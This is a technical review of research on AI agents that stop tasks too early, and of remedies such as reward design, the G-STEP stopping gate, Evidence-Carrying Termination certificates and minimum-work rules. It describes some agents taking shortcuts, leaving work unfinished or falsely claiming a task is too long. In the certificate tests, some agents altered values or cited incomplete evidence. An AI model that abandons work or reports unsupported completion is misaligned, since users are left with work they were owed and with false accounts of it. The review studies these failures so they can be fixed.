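A common remedy is to reward efficiency only when the answer is right. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes the training of a small coding agent, applies its length penalty only to completed, successful runs:

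```
reward = 1                   if n ≤ N
reward = 1 - α ln(n / N)     if n > N
```

Here n is the number of tokens the agent wrote, N is the number it can write without penalty, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Being shorter doesn't increase a failed run's reward. *LexiHorizon* (2026) instead gives search agents a small bonus for each call, up to 30 calls, and multiplies the bonus by the reward for the answer, so a wrong answer gets no bonus.

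Rewards for correct answers do not always shorten runs. According to *LightSearcher* (2025), search models trained with such rewards tend to call tools too often. In the experiments with failing sources, Search-R1 stopped too early on 27% of questions, answering from memory after one or two searches, and searched too long on 45%, using its whole budget.

### Which turn the reward reaches

A single score for a whole run also does not show which decision deserves the credit. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Critical-State RL*, found an example in BFCL's `miss_func` tasks, which withhold a needed function for one turn. In one group of runs, the model correctly held back every time, but the reward still varied between 0 and 1 because of what happened later. Training on those scores would reward some correct pauses and punish others.

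The researchers estimated how far the reward depended on the action at each turn. They held each action fixed, reran what followed, and compared the average rewards of different actions. They then trained a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model on one turn at a time:

| Tasks | Turn trained | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| `miss_func` | After the function returns | 14.0% | 28.3% |
| `miss_func` | While the function is missing | 14.0% | 9.5% |
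| `miss_param` | Before the user supplies the value | 43.5% | 47.3% |
| `miss_param` | After the user supplies the value | 43.5% | 44.5% |

In both categories, the estimate correctly identified the turn that gained more. The 28.3% is an average over four training runs. The first row is good evidence that well-targeted training can reduce early stops after a missing function becomes available.

Training the model to copy examples worked less well. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned it on target responses for the same `miss_func` turn, the best fine-tuned version scored six points below the starting model. It had started calling the tool when it should not.

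Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, found a similar loss when they trained on whole example conversations. Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on about 700 multi-turn examples lowered its multi-turn BFCL score from 22.7% to 15.9%, while the same number of single-turn examples lowered it only to 20.2%. They suspect the longer examples contained mistakes the model learned to copy. The score covers every kind of error, so the result does not show that the model learned to stop sooner.

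### A distilled model that skips required calls

*When Top-K Misses the Decision* (Shen, Chen and Mao, 2026) measured missed calls more directly in a study of distillation, where a student model learns to match a teacher's probabilities for each next token. The study used two teachers, one for making tool calls and one for answering directly. To save data, each teacher sent only its 32 most likely tokens.

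Because of that shortcut, training could raise the probability of the token that opens a tool call when a prompt needed a tool, but could rarely lower it when the student should have answered directly. On direct-answer prompts, the token appeared in the teacher's list only 0.4% of the time. The student called a tool in 14.2% of the cases where it should have answered directly.

Restoring the missing token only at the start of the response barely helped, because the student began with text and made the call later. Restoring it at every position cut unneeded calls to 3.7%. Adding an unrelated token of similar probability instead left the rate at 13.3%, so the effect came from this particular token rather than a longer list.

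The full correction also made the student miss calls it needed. The share of required calls it made fell from 91.5 to 79.1%. In multi-turn BFCL conversations, the two versions of the correction compared as follows:

| Measure | Restored at the first position | Restored at every position |
|---|---|---|
| Turns needing a call on which the model made one | 83.2% | 73.2% |
| Turns needing no call on which it made none | 47.4% | 61.5% |
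| Turns completed correctly, in three task categories | 32.5% | 28.6% |

Changing the training signal thus made the model end more turns without making a required call. This intervention shows that discouraging unneeded calls can also cause early stops, but not that distillation normally does, since the uncorrected student tended to make too many calls. The first measure also counts a turn as covered if the model made any call, even if it abandoned the turn halfway.

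A milder correction added the student's own 32 most likely tokens to the teacher's list. It cut unneeded calls to 7.4% and kept more of the required calls, leaving their share at 87.0%.

### Wrapping up as the context fills

In 2025, developers began to report that some models hurried to finish when they seemed to be running out of context. Fortune (2025) described findings from the AI company Cognition that Claude Sonnet 4.5 took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished as it neared its own estimate of its context limit, even when it had plenty of room left. The behaviour became known as "context anxiety".

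Anthropic saw the same problem in its work on long programming tasks. Compaction, which summarises the earlier conversation, was not enough to prevent it. The developers had to clear the context entirely and start a fresh agent with notes from the previous one. The problem largely disappeared with Claude Opus 4.5, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* calls the resets "dead weight" on that model.

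The reports do not compare rates of early stopping with and without the resets. A reset also removes the clutter of a long history, which Anthropic describes as a separate cause of poor work. The improvement therefore does not show that awareness of a limit caused the early stopping.

*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross et al., 2026) studied the behaviour under controlled conditions, though without a tool-call loop. Six models attempted Tower of Hanoi puzzles, in which the number of moves roughly doubles with each added disk. Every puzzle fitted within the token limits. A panel of language models checked the reasoning for claims that the task was too long to complete. These claims appeared in 73.4% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures but only 10.7% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

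Accuracy was 15.3 points lower when the reasoning contained such a claim, after adjusting for the model and the number of disks. This is a correlation, and a model may make the claim because its attempt is already going badly. Wrong attempts with such claims were also longer than other wrong attempts, so the models were not simply quitting early. The models that made the claims overestimated how many tokens they had used by 24%, but they gave the estimate only after the attempt, so it can't show whether the overestimate came before the claim.

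Their fine-tuning experiment is stronger evidence. They trained GPT-OSS-20B on correct solutions that contained no such claims, then tested it on puzzles with disk counts that were not in the training data. On seven-disk puzzles, the rate of claims fell from 63% to 34%, but accuracy rose only from 3.3% to 6.7%. Training can clearly reduce this kind of giving up. The model still failed almost all of the seven-disk puzzles, which suggests that many of the abandoned attempts would have failed even if it had continued.

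Newer models still differ in how they respond as their context fills. In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026) let four models summarise parts of their own history and warned them when space ran low. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, Claude Opus 5.5 usually answered at the first warning, while GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro mostly summarised and carried on. When the limit was tight, Opus also scored lower than it did with automatic summarising, which would fit with answering too soon. But the limit in this test was real, so answering at the warning was not always a mistake.

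Advising the models to wait until the context was 85% full had a large effect on when they summarised. Kimi K3 first summarised at about 84% of a 128,000-token limit with this advice, and at 29% without it. Devoto and colleagues suggest that Kimi's training, which penalised overly long runs, may have taught it to save space, but they did not test this. The evidence is also about when models summarise, rather than when they stop.

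A stated limit can also prolong a search, as the budget prompt did for Qwen2.5-7B. To isolate the effect of awareness, an experimenter would have to vary how much space the model is told it has while keeping the real amount fixed. If early stops did not change, that would count against awareness as the explanation.

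## G-STEP, a trained gate at the stopping point

Zhang and colleagues, whose calculator experiments measured the accuracy lost to function calling, also built a gate to recover some of it. G-STEP is a small neural network that runs each time the agent tries to give its answer. It uses the record of the run to estimate the probability that the agent should have kept using its tools. If that probability is at least 5%, the harness sends the agent back to check its work.

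On arithmetic, the gate raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 50.64% to 69.12%. The other two models gained much less, and on document questions the changes were small or negative. In every case, the same model did better when it reasoned without tools.

A gate can also control whether a model's proposed tool call runs. *ToolGate* (2026), which cites the same findings on the cost of tool use, describes one such gate.

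### Labels from pairs of runs

The network learns from past runs labelled "continue" or "commit". To get them, Zhang and colleagues had each model attempt every question twice. In one run, the agent had to begin with a tool call and could then make more, up to a limit. In the other, it had no tools and reasoned its way to an answer. A program compared both answers with the answer key and applied the first rule that fitted:

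| Rule | Condition | Label | Example from the clips question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The tool run was right | Commit | Calculates 48 + 48/2 and answers 72 |
| 2 | The tool run was wrong, but plain reasoning was right | Continue | Answers 24 with the calculator and 72 without it |
| 3 | Both were wrong, and the tool run had fewer than two calls | Continue | Answers 24 after one call, and 96 without the calculator |
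| 4 | Both were wrong, and the tool run had two or more calls | Commit | Doubles 48, adds 48 and answers 144, with or without the calculator |

Rule 2 is the main training signal. A model that solves a question by plain reasoning but fails it with a calculator has the necessary ability, so something about the tool run probably interfered. A second look should be most likely to correct these answers. They are also common. Going by the main arithmetic experiment, rule 2 would cover about 38% of all Qwen3-4B runs.

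Rule 3 is based on a guess that a wrong answer after a single call comes from doing too little work. Rule 4 trains the gate to accept an answer known to be wrong, on the theory that more steps wouldn't help.

On HotpotQA, the document questions, rule 3 probably supplied most of the "continue" labels. Plain reasoning solved only about 112 of the 494 items that Qwen3-4B got wrong with tools. The agent averaged 1.07 calls, so if every run had at least one call, no more than about 7% of runs had two or more. Rule 4 could then apply to at most about 130 wrong answers, leaving roughly 250 or more for rule 3. Most of the questions the gate learned to send back on this test would then be ones the model couldn't answer with or without tools.

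To label the training runs, Zhang and colleagues inferred the benefit of another step from a separate run with a different prompt, rather than continuing each run once and checking whether the answer improved. The labels therefore mark wrong answers that the model could perhaps have gotten right, which may not be the same answers that another tool call would fix.

### Turning a run into 120 numbers

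The network's input is 120 numbers that describe the agent's state after its first tool call. They include only information available during a live run, which excludes the answer key and the plain-reasoning result.

Twenty-four of the numbers are measurements covering the agent's progress (such as how much of its tool budget remains), the stability of its output, the agreement between its answer and its reasoning, signs of uncertainty, a rough indicator of evidence quality, and properties of its tool calls. Zhang and colleagues name these groups but do not define each measurement, so anyone rebuilding the gate has to fill in the details.

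The other 96 numbers are a crude fingerprint of the agent's wording, with 64 for its reasoning and 32 for the last tool output. They come from the hashing trick, which sorts pieces of text into a fixed number of bins. In its usual form, for the reasoning text, it works like this:

```
bin(word)  = MD5(word) mod 64
count[b]   = number of words that fall in bin b
feature[b] = count[b] / sqrt(sum of all squared counts)
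```

MD5 is a standard function that turns any text into a large, random-looking number. The last line scales the 64 values so that long and short texts are comparable. The method needs no vocabulary list, but it can put unrelated words in the same bin, and it discards word order.

The features that Zhang and colleagues describe don't include the wording of the question. Without it, the gate can't compare the answer with the question, which it would need to do in the clips run. It has to rely on indirect signs, such as a single call or reasoning with no mention of a total.

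### Training the network

The network has two hidden layers, with 128 and 64 units:

```
x  = the 120 features, each rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1
h1 = relu(W1 x + b1)         128 units
h2 = relu(W2 h1 + b2)        64 units
P(continue) = sigmoid(w3 h2 + b3)
```

The function `relu` replaces negative values with zero, and `sigmoid` maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The gate has about 24,000 adjustable weights, compared with 4 billion in the smallest model it was tested on.

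Zhang and colleagues trained the network with Adam, a common optimisation method, using a learning rate of 0.001 and a mild penalty on large weights (0.0001). They held out a tenth of the training data and stopped when performance on it had not improved for 20 passes. They counted labels they were more confident in two or three times as much as weak ones, and gave extra weight to certain targeted errors.

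They also kept all five versions of each question together in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise the network could have trained on one version and matched its wording to another in the test. The arithmetic gate had 250 questions for training and 250 for testing, and the HotpotQA gate had 178 and 179.

### What happens when the agent tries to answer

In a live run, the harness calls the gate whenever the model replies without a tool call:

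```
p = network(features(history, reply))
if p < 0.05, or the limit on extra steps is reached,
   or the agent is making no progress:
    return the answer
otherwise:
    add the continuation prompt to history
    query the model again
```

Zhang and colleagues suggest a limit of three extra steps. They also check for repeated expressions, so that an agent can't keep sending 48/2 to the calculator, but they don't specify what counts as no progress. They say they set the threshold of 0.05 "empirically", but not on which questions. If they used the test questions to choose it, the reported gains are somewhat too high.

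The basic continuation prompt repeats the last tool result and asks the agent to check whether it used the right numbers and completed every step. If something is wrong or missing, the agent should call the calculator with a corrected, complete expression. Otherwise, it should return its final answer. The paper describes the prompt as forcing at least one more tool call, but this wording lets the agent repeat its earlier answer without making one.

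A second version, marked +CRITIC, adds a reflection step in which the agent reasons in words before it acts. It has four prompts:

- plan the calculation, then call the calculator with a corrected expression
- re-derive the solution, since the previous result may be wrong, and reuse no earlier expression
- explain why a repeated expression is wrong and try a different one
- re-read the question, list the key numbers and check each step, calling the calculator only if something is wrong.

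The first three ask for a new expression whether or not the old one was right.

Suppose G-STEP is applied to the clips run, with invented probabilities. The agent calculates 48/2 and answers 24. The features record one successful call, plenty of remaining budget and an answer that matches the tool result. The network returns 0.40, so the harness adds the basic prompt. Asked whether it completed every step, the agent notices that it left out April, sends 48 + 48/2 to the calculator, gets 72 and answers 72. The gate runs again, returns 0.03 and commits the answer.

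A second reading of 0.10 would have sent the agent back again, even though the gate estimated a 90% chance that it should stop. With the basic prompt, the agent could repeat 72 and lose only a step. The second reflection prompt would tell it that 72 may be wrong and that it must not reuse the expression that produced it. The agent might then reach 72 another way, such as 48 * 1.5, or change a correct plan.

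### Results on held-out questions

The test sets contain 1,250 arithmetic items and 895 document items, counting all five versions of each question. For the two Qwen3 models, accuracy was as follows, with the change from the ungated agent in numbers of answers:

| Test and model | No gate | Gate | Gate with reflection | Plain reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 50.64% | 69.12% (+231) | 74.88% (+303) | 82.64% |
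| GSM8K, Qwen3-32B | 73.28% | 77.04% (+47) | 77.44% (+52) | 91.20% |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-4B | 73.18% | 74.97% (+16) | 74.53% (+12) | 76.87% |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-32B | 83.02% | 82.90% (−1) | 82.10% (−8) | 84.15% |

GPT-4.1-mini's scores barely changed. On arithmetic it scored 75.52% with the basic gate, and the better of the two gated versions beat the ungated agent by 0.64 points, or eight answers. On HotpotQA the ungated agent scored 86.37%. The score was 85.81% with the basic gate, five fewer correct answers than the ungated agent, and 87.04% with reflection, six more than the ungated agent.

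Reflection also produced a large gain for Qwen3-4B when the arithmetic questions included similar events involving other people as distractors. Its accuracy on these 250 questions rose from 44.4% to 70.4%.

The item count overstates the evidence, because an agent that fails one version of a question will often fail the others. If all five versions always changed together, the 231 extra answers would amount to about 46 questions out of 250, which is still too many to be chance. The 47 extra answers for Qwen3-32B would amount to only nine questions, and the 16 on HotpotQA to three.

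*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), which compares customer-service agents with and without gates, uses a suitable test for such data. The test adds up the per-task differences in successes, then randomly flips the sign of each difference 20,000 times to see how large a total could arise by chance. In the most lopsided comparison, 17 of the 21 pairs of runs with different outcomes went the same way. The p-value was 0.03, but it rose to 0.24 after correction for eight comparisons. Zhang and colleagues report no test of this kind, so only the Qwen3-4B arithmetic result is clearly more than noise.

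### How much of the gap the gate closed

Zhang and colleagues summarise each result as gap closure, the share of the difference between the ungated agent and plain reasoning that the gate recovered:

```
gap closure = (gated accuracy - ungated accuracy)
              / (plain reasoning accuracy - ungated accuracy)
```

For Qwen3-4B on arithmetic this gives (74.88 − 50.64) / (82.64 − 50.64), or 75.75%. This figure is for whichever version of the gate scored better on the test questions, but a developer would have to choose a version in advance. The basic gate closed 57.75% of the same gap.

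Gap closure is nearly meaningless when the gap is small. The highest closure, 85.72%, was for GPT-4.1-mini on HotpotQA, where plain reasoning got seven more answers right than the ungated agent and the reflection version recovered six of them. The basic gate widened the gap to twelve. On arithmetic, the same model's gap was 164 answers, and the better version recovered eight.

According to Zhang and colleagues, the gate works best where most errors first appear under the no-op condition, as they did for Qwen3-4B on arithmetic, and has little to recover on HotpotQA. They add that Qwen3-32B lost more to the prompt format, which further tool steps can't repair, and that it seemed less able to find a new approach when sent back.

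The explanation fits HotpotQA well, but it doesn't account for GPT-4.1-mini on arithmetic. GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B had almost the same share of errors that first appeared under the no-op condition, and GPT-4.1-mini lost less to format. Yet the gate closed only 5% of GPT-4.1-mini's gap, compared with 23% of Qwen3-32B's.

On arithmetic, plain reasoning remained ahead of the better gated version by 97 answers for Qwen3-4B, 172 for Qwen3-32B and 156 for GPT-4.1-mini. The simplest remedy for these questions is to remove the calculator. Zhang and colleagues accept that the gate is a partial fix and say larger improvements will require better models.

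### Would any request to continue have worked as well?

Qwen3-4B did better with the gate and its prompts than without them, but the results don't show whether the network's choice of which answers to send back contributed to the improvement. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the gate sent an agent back, how many answers it corrected or made wrong, or how many extra calls it caused. They also don't compare it with a harness that always prompts the agent to continue once, or with one that does so at random.

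The low threshold makes these omissions serious. Under the labelling rules, 38 to 48% of Qwen3-4B's arithmetic runs would count as "continue", so even a perfect network would send back that share of answers. An imperfect network that commits only when the estimated probability is below 5% would probably send back many more, perhaps most.

If so, a harness with no network might do just as well. Without the gate, Qwen3-4B got 633 of the arithmetic items right and 617 wrong. Suppose a harness sent every answer back once, and this corrected 40% of the wrong answers and spoiled 3% of the right ones. It would gain 247 answers and lose 19, for a net gain of 228, almost the same as the gate's 231. These rates are invented, but the published results don't rule them out. This control would take one line of code.

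Comparing G-STEP with a random gate would test more directly whether the network can pick out wrong answers. *SAVER* (2026), which audits the answers of models that compare images, treats a gate as informative only if its precision, the share of the answers it sends back that are wrong, is higher than that of a random gate that fires equally often. A random gate's precision equals the agent's error rate, which was 49% for Qwen3-4B on arithmetic and 17% for Qwen3-32B on HotpotQA. The gains in the results table roughly follow the error rates, as they would if the gate could not pick out wrong answers.

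Some gates pass such a test. In *Thinking Fast, Anywhere* (2026), a small model takes over decisions from a larger one, and a gate hands the uncertain ones back. When decisions were instead delegated at random at the same rate, disagreements with the larger model rose more than fourfold. G-STEP might also pass, but its features are crude, so this needs to be demonstrated.

A gate that intervenes often may also lower scores. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) reports tests of a gate that overrode the actions of tool-using agents at several thresholds. On unfamiliar tasks, the gate raised the score by 0.0355 when it overrode about 10% of actions, but lowered it by 0.0072 when it overrode 42%. The study also ran the unmodified agent twice to measure how much scores vary between runs. A similar comparison would show whether G-STEP's loss of one answer in 895, or GPT-4.1-mini's gain of eight in 1,250,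 is more than random variation.

Zhang and colleagues could split the results by whether the gate fired without running new experiments, since they must already have the logs. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) does this for an airline-booking agent and finds that 25 of 31 additional successes came from tasks where a gate had fired. For G-STEP, the split would also show the false continuations, including those where the agent changed a right answer. On HotpotQA with Qwen3-32B, a net loss of one answer could mean that the gate rarely fired, or that it corrected 30 answers and spoiled 31.

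Comparing G-STEP with an oracle gate, which uses the answer key to send back only wrong answers, would show how much better selection could raise accuracy. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) made this comparison for a learned gate that corrects reasoning. Average accuracy was 55.3% with the learned gate and 55.9% with the oracle, so perfect selection would have added only 0.6 points. If G-STEP came equally close to its oracle, the remaining gap to plain reasoning would have to come from the continuation prompts or the model.

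G-STEP can add up to three steps to each answer, but without a firing rate, we can't tell how much extra computation its gains require. *MemMend* (2026), a system that revises answers to questions about past conversations, counts the calls when it compares its gate with reviewing every answer. Loosening one of the MemMend gate's rules added 226 calls and improved the judged score by only 0.15 points.

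### What the continuation prompt may have repaired

Even if the network selects well, much of the improvement could come from the prompts. The reflection prompts ask the agent to plan in words, which the original instructions discouraged but plain reasoning allowed. That may explain why reflection added 72 correct answers for Qwen3-4B on arithmetic. Putting the same request in the original instructions, with no gate, would test this. If accuracy rose as much, letting the agent reason from the start would be enough, without a check at the end.

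The basic prompt also specifies a "COMPLETE multistep expression". The original instructions lack this hint and suggest one call per operation, which makes it easy to stop after the first call.

Some repairs may have fixed the format of the answer. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) gives its own learned gate features that record whether a program could read the first answer, because a revision may mainly fix formatting. G-STEP's agents had to return their answers as structured data, and every continuation prompt repeats that instruction. Exact-match scoring may also matter. On HotpotQA, Qwen3-4B's answers had to match the reference answer exactly, while the other two models' answers only had to include it. Some of the 16 answers that Qwen3-4B gained might therefore have been right in substance before the gate ran.

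### Tasks that cannot be done without tools

Zhang and colleagues tested the gate on new questions from the same two collections it was trained on, with the same kinds of distractors. They did not test whether a gate trained on arithmetic works on document questions, or whether either gate works on longer tasks such as programming.

The labelling method would have trouble there. Rule 2 depends on a model that can solve the task without tools, and reasoning alone cannot edit a codebase or read 240 files. Rule 2 would therefore almost never apply, and nearly every "continue" label would come from rule 3, which requires fewer than two tool calls. An agent that stopped after opening 87 of 240 proofs has made far more calls than that, so rule 4 would label its run "commit", and the gate would learn to accept the kind of early stop it should catch. A version for long tasks would need labels from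 another source, most directly from continuing unfinished runs and recording which ones improved.

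## Completion checks and instructions to continue

G-STEP relies on indirect signs that more work would help. A completion check is a stricter gate that compares the answer with stated requirements and recorded evidence. Developers also use looser methods, such as requiring a minimum amount of work or telling the agent to keep going.

### A certificate for each answer

Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, describes a completion check called Evidence-Carrying Termination (ECT). To finish, the agent must submit a certificate that links each part of its answer to tool results. An ordinary program, with no language model in it, then decides whether the agent may stop. It works from three documents:

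- The contract lists the items a complete answer must contain. For each item, it sets the people, things and dates that the evidence must cover, the number of tool results, the permitted calculations and the acceptable rounding error. The agent does not write the contract during the run.
- The ledger records the tool results. Each entry, called a receipt, identifies the call, the value it returned and what that value covers, and shows whether the call succeeded.
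- The certificate is the agent's case for stopping. For each item, it gives a value, the receipts behind it and the calculation that produces the value from them.

The certificate also contains digests, which are short codes computed from the task description and the ledger. If either has changed, the codes no longer match. In simplified form, the program runs these checks:

```
if the task or ledger digest does not match:              continue
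if a required item is missing, or a forbidden one added:  continue
for each required item:
    if a cited receipt is absent, failed or unvalidated:  continue
    if the receipts have the wrong number or coverage:    continue
    if the contract does not permit the calculation:      continue
    if redoing the calculation gives another value:       continue
commit
```

The last check in the loop is the deterministic replay, in which the program redoes the calculation using a fixed list of operations such as sums, differences, ratios and rankings. Every "continue" result includes a code for the reason. If the program crashes, the result is also "continue".

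In a variant of the clips example, suppose Natalia's sales are in a database. The contract requires one item, the total for April and May, calculated as the sum of one receipt for each month. The agent looks up only May, gets 24 and submits it. The program sends the answer back because the April receipt is missing. The agent looks up April, gets 48, and cites both receipts but still claims 24. The replay gives 72, so the program sends the answer back again. When the agent claims 72, the program commits.

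If the database wrongly had 42 for April, the program would accept 66. Liu stresses that a certificate shows only that the record supports the answer, which may still be false. Liu also credits several earlier systems with the general idea, including Goal-Autopilot, which accepts a declaration of "done" only after running checks.

### Detecting planted faults

Liu first tested ECT on prepared records of 36 synthetic-data tasks, such as looking up a value, adding up a column or comparing two periods. Each task had a clean record that a gate should accept and eight faulty ones that it should send back. One faulty record lacked a required item. In others, the evidence was about the wrong thing, or the agent had altered a correct value after retrieving it.

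| Check | Faulty records accepted (of 288) | Clean records not accepted (of 36) |
|---|---|---|
| Termination critic from an existing agent program | 252 | 0 |
| Language model that reads the whole record | 56 | 18 |
| Program that knows the right answer | 144 | 0 |
| ECT | 0 | 0 |

Liu designed the faults to violate the requirements that ECT checks, which makes ECT's perfect score less impressive. The termination critic was also a weak baseline, because its built-in rules decided every case without calling a language model and accepted every faulty record except those where the agent was repeating a call.

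An ablation removed ECT's checks one at a time. Without the check for missing items, ECT accepted all 36 records that lacked one. Without the replay, it accepted all 36 with an altered value. Without the check on what the evidence covered, it accepted 12 of the 36 relevant records. Removing the check for failed calls or the check for invented receipts made no difference, because other checks caught the same records.

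The program that was given the right answer accepted half of the faulty records, presumably because their answers were correct and only the evidence was defective. Sending such a record back is a success by Liu's standard, but it is also a false continuation if the answer is already right and complete. ECT therefore requires more than a correct answer, which may be worth the extra work in an audit but not in a casual search.

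### Runs with a live agent

In the second study, a model could respond to the gate. Liu started each of 24 new tasks from two points, one where the work was complete and one where it was incomplete but the agent could still finish it. Liu tested each of four gates three times from every starting point, for a total of 576 runs. The agent could make up to four decisions and three more tool calls.

The controller in the table is the full program, which includes the termination critic and makes one attempt to recover when the agent is stuck. The main analysis leaves out two tasks whose fault tested ECT's trust assumptions, so each gate has 66 runs from complete starts and 66 from incomplete ones.

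| Gate | Premature stops (of 66 incomplete starts) | Supported completions (of 132) | False continuations (of 66 complete starts) | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination critic | 47 | 84 | 0 | 1.02 |
| Controller | 40 | 92 | 0 | 1.09 |
| Language model that reads the whole record | 18 | 64 | 21 | 2.34 |
| ECT | 0 | 97 | 0 | 1.99 |

ECT prevented all the premature stops, but it produced only five more supported completions than the controller. The 95% interval for that gain runs from zero to nine percentage points, so there may have been no real gain. Liu set out to show only that ECT would not lower completions by more than ten points, and ECT clearly passed that test.

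Neither ECT nor the controller sent back any run from a complete start, so all 66 of those runs probably count as supported completions. That would leave 31 completions from incomplete starts with ECT and 26 with the controller. The controller's other 40 runs ended in premature stops. ECT's other 35 runs ended without an accepted answer, for example because the agent used up its decisions. ECT therefore mostly turned unsupported answers into visible failures rather than correct answers. This still helps users, because they know the work is unfinished.

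In 18 of the runs from incomplete starts, the agent under ECT successfully carried out a recovery step, and 17 of these runs ended in a supported completion. The remaining 14 completions probably needed only a corrected value or citation, not new evidence.

Compared with the controller, ECT added an average of 0.90 steps, 4,653 tokens, 2.34 seconds and $0.00246 per run. Over 132 runs, that adds up to about 32 cents, or less than a cent for each premature stop it prevented. However, the number of steps nearly doubled, which would matter more for an agent whose steps are slow or expensive.

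### A critic that reads everything

An alternative to a contract is to give a language model the whole record and ask it whether the agent has finished. This critic allowed fewer than half as many premature stops as the controller, but it sent back 21 of the 66 runs that started complete. It had the fewest supported completions of the four gates, at 64, and used the most steps.

The critic was about as good as ECT at getting the missing work done, with successful recovery steps in 19 runs against ECT's 18, but it was poor at judging when to stop. It also made both kinds of mistake on the prepared records, where it rejected half of the clean ones. Liu used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, and a stronger model might make fewer mistakes of both kinds. Still, the result shows that a critic can misjudge the evidence even when it has all of it.

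### Who writes the requirements

ECT depends on a correct contract. In the clips example, whoever writes the contract has to work out that the answer is the sum of two monthly figures, which is most of the problem. Writing a contract for a single question may take as long as answering it, but a company that produces the same sales report every month could write the contract once and reuse it.

The contract must also state the goal in terms the program can check. For the reviews of 240 mathematical proofs in OverclaimBench, it could require a receipt for every file, which would catch an agent that opened only 87. It could not check whether the agent understood the proofs, because no operation on ECT's list does that. The same applies to most written reports and much of programming.

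The software that turns tool results into receipts must also be trustworthy. The digests reveal changes to the ledger, but a faulty or malicious program could fill it with false entries that are consistent with each other.

Liu's second study included three new kinds of fault. In 18 of the runs with these faults, ECT had no premature stops, while the controller had six. ECT had 31 supported completions out of 36, and the controller had 30. All the tasks were still synthetic, and Liu planted the faults in equal numbers, so the results don't show how often ECT would prevent an early stop in ordinary use, or how often an ordinary agent would fail to produce an acceptable certificate for good work.

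### A minimum number of questions

A harness can also block an agent from answering until it has done a certain amount of work. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on logic puzzles with missing facts. The model gets some facts and rules about a person called Alice and has to decide whether she has a certain trait. At each step, it can ask about one other trait or give its answer.

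The number of missing facts, k, is the smallest number that will settle the question whatever the replies are. Suppose Alice is elegant if and only if she is busy, elated and uptight, and the model knows none of these. Then k is 3, because it takes three replies to establish that she is elegant, although a single "no" would show that she isn't.

Huang and colleagues measured final sufficiency, the share of runs in which the model had gathered enough facts by the end to settle the question, regardless of its answer. On puzzles with three missing facts, the four models in the experiment ended 14 to 73% of runs without enough facts. Most of these runs presumably ended because the model answered too early, although some may have reached the limit of ten questions.

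They then rejected any answer that came before the third question and told the model to ask another question. The model could still choose its own questions, and it could stop after three even if it had asked the wrong ones. Each model attempted 400 puzzles.

| Model | Enough facts, no minimum | Enough facts, minimum of three | Average questions, no minimum | Average questions, minimum of three |
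|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 56.0% | 65.7% | 4.7 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 27.5% | 53.2% | 3.7 | 4.9 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 81.8% | 82.5% | 6.5 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 85.8% | 88.7% | 5.5 | 5.6 |

The rule clearly helped the two Qwen models, but the changes for the other two could be due to chance. Those two already asked more than five questions on average, so the minimum would rarely have affected them, and their failures probably came from asking about the wrong traits.

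The Qwen models asked more questions than the rule required. Huang and colleagues suggest that rejecting an answer signaled to the model that it lacked information, which made it more cautious for the rest of the run. If so, part of the benefit came from the rejection message rather than from the minimum number of questions.

They do not report how the rule affected accuracy, but a rough estimate is possible for Qwen3-30B. Without the rule, the model answered 61.8% of the puzzles correctly. If it was always right when it had enough facts, it was right 47% of the time when it had too few, about the rate expected from guessing on a yes-or-no question. At the same rates, the rule would raise its accuracy to about 75%. Accuracy would rise by only about half as much as sufficiency, because many of the premature answers were already right by chance.

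The harness needs the value of k to apply the rule, which is a serious practical problem. Huang and colleagues knew k because they had built the puzzles, and they acknowledge that the rule gives the model a hint about how much is missing. Asking the model for k would not work well, because with two facts missing, models underestimated it more than four times as often as they overestimated it. Even a correct k can force unnecessary questions, for example when the first reply shows that Alice isn't elegant.

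A minimum makes more sense when every task of a given type needs the same amount of work. In the same study's school arithmetic problems, a model needed to ask one question for each missing quantity. With four quantities missing, gpt-oss-120B asked 2.4 questions on average and got 31.8% of the answers right, while GPT-5-mini asked 3.99 and got 99.7% right. A minimum of four would catch most of gpt-oss-120B's early answers and would almost never delay GPT-5-mini. Huang and colleagues didn't try a minimum on these problems.

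Models that rarely stop too early may also tend to continue too long. On the logic puzzles with three missing facts, GPT-5 gathered enough facts in 95.5% of runs but kept asking questions after that point in 81.5%. Gemini 3 Flash asked unnecessary questions in 27% of runs but gathered enough facts in 40.5%.

### Telling the agent to persist

The simplest method is an instruction in the prompt. In the puzzle experiment, the prompt warned every model that the initial facts were insufficient and told it not to guess. When Huang and colleagues removed this instruction, the share of logic-puzzle runs with enough facts fell by 14.1 points for Qwen3-4B, but the changes for three other models were no larger than the variation between repeated runs. On a second set of puzzles, about gene networks, removing it lowered the share by 5 to 14 points for three models and had no clear effect on GPT-5-mini.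 Such instructions seem to help weaker models most.

OpenAI has recommended telling several generations of its models to persist, but it gives a figure for the effect on only one of them. *Using GPT-4.1*, its guide to a model from 2025, recommends reminding agents to keep going until they have completely resolved the user's request, to look things up with their tools instead of guessing, and to plan before each call and reflect on the result. Together, these three reminders raised the model's score on an internal version of SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, by "close to 20%".

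It is unclear whether the 20% gain from the reminders means 20 percentage points or a fifth of the earlier score. GPT-4.1 solved 55% of the problems in OpenAI's best set-up. If that set-up included the reminders, the score without them would have been about 35% if the gain was 20 points, or 46% if it was a fifth. Either would be a large gain, but OpenAI doesn't say how much of it came from the instruction to persist. It attributes a 4% increase to explicit planning. The reminder about tools could also have helped without making runs longer.

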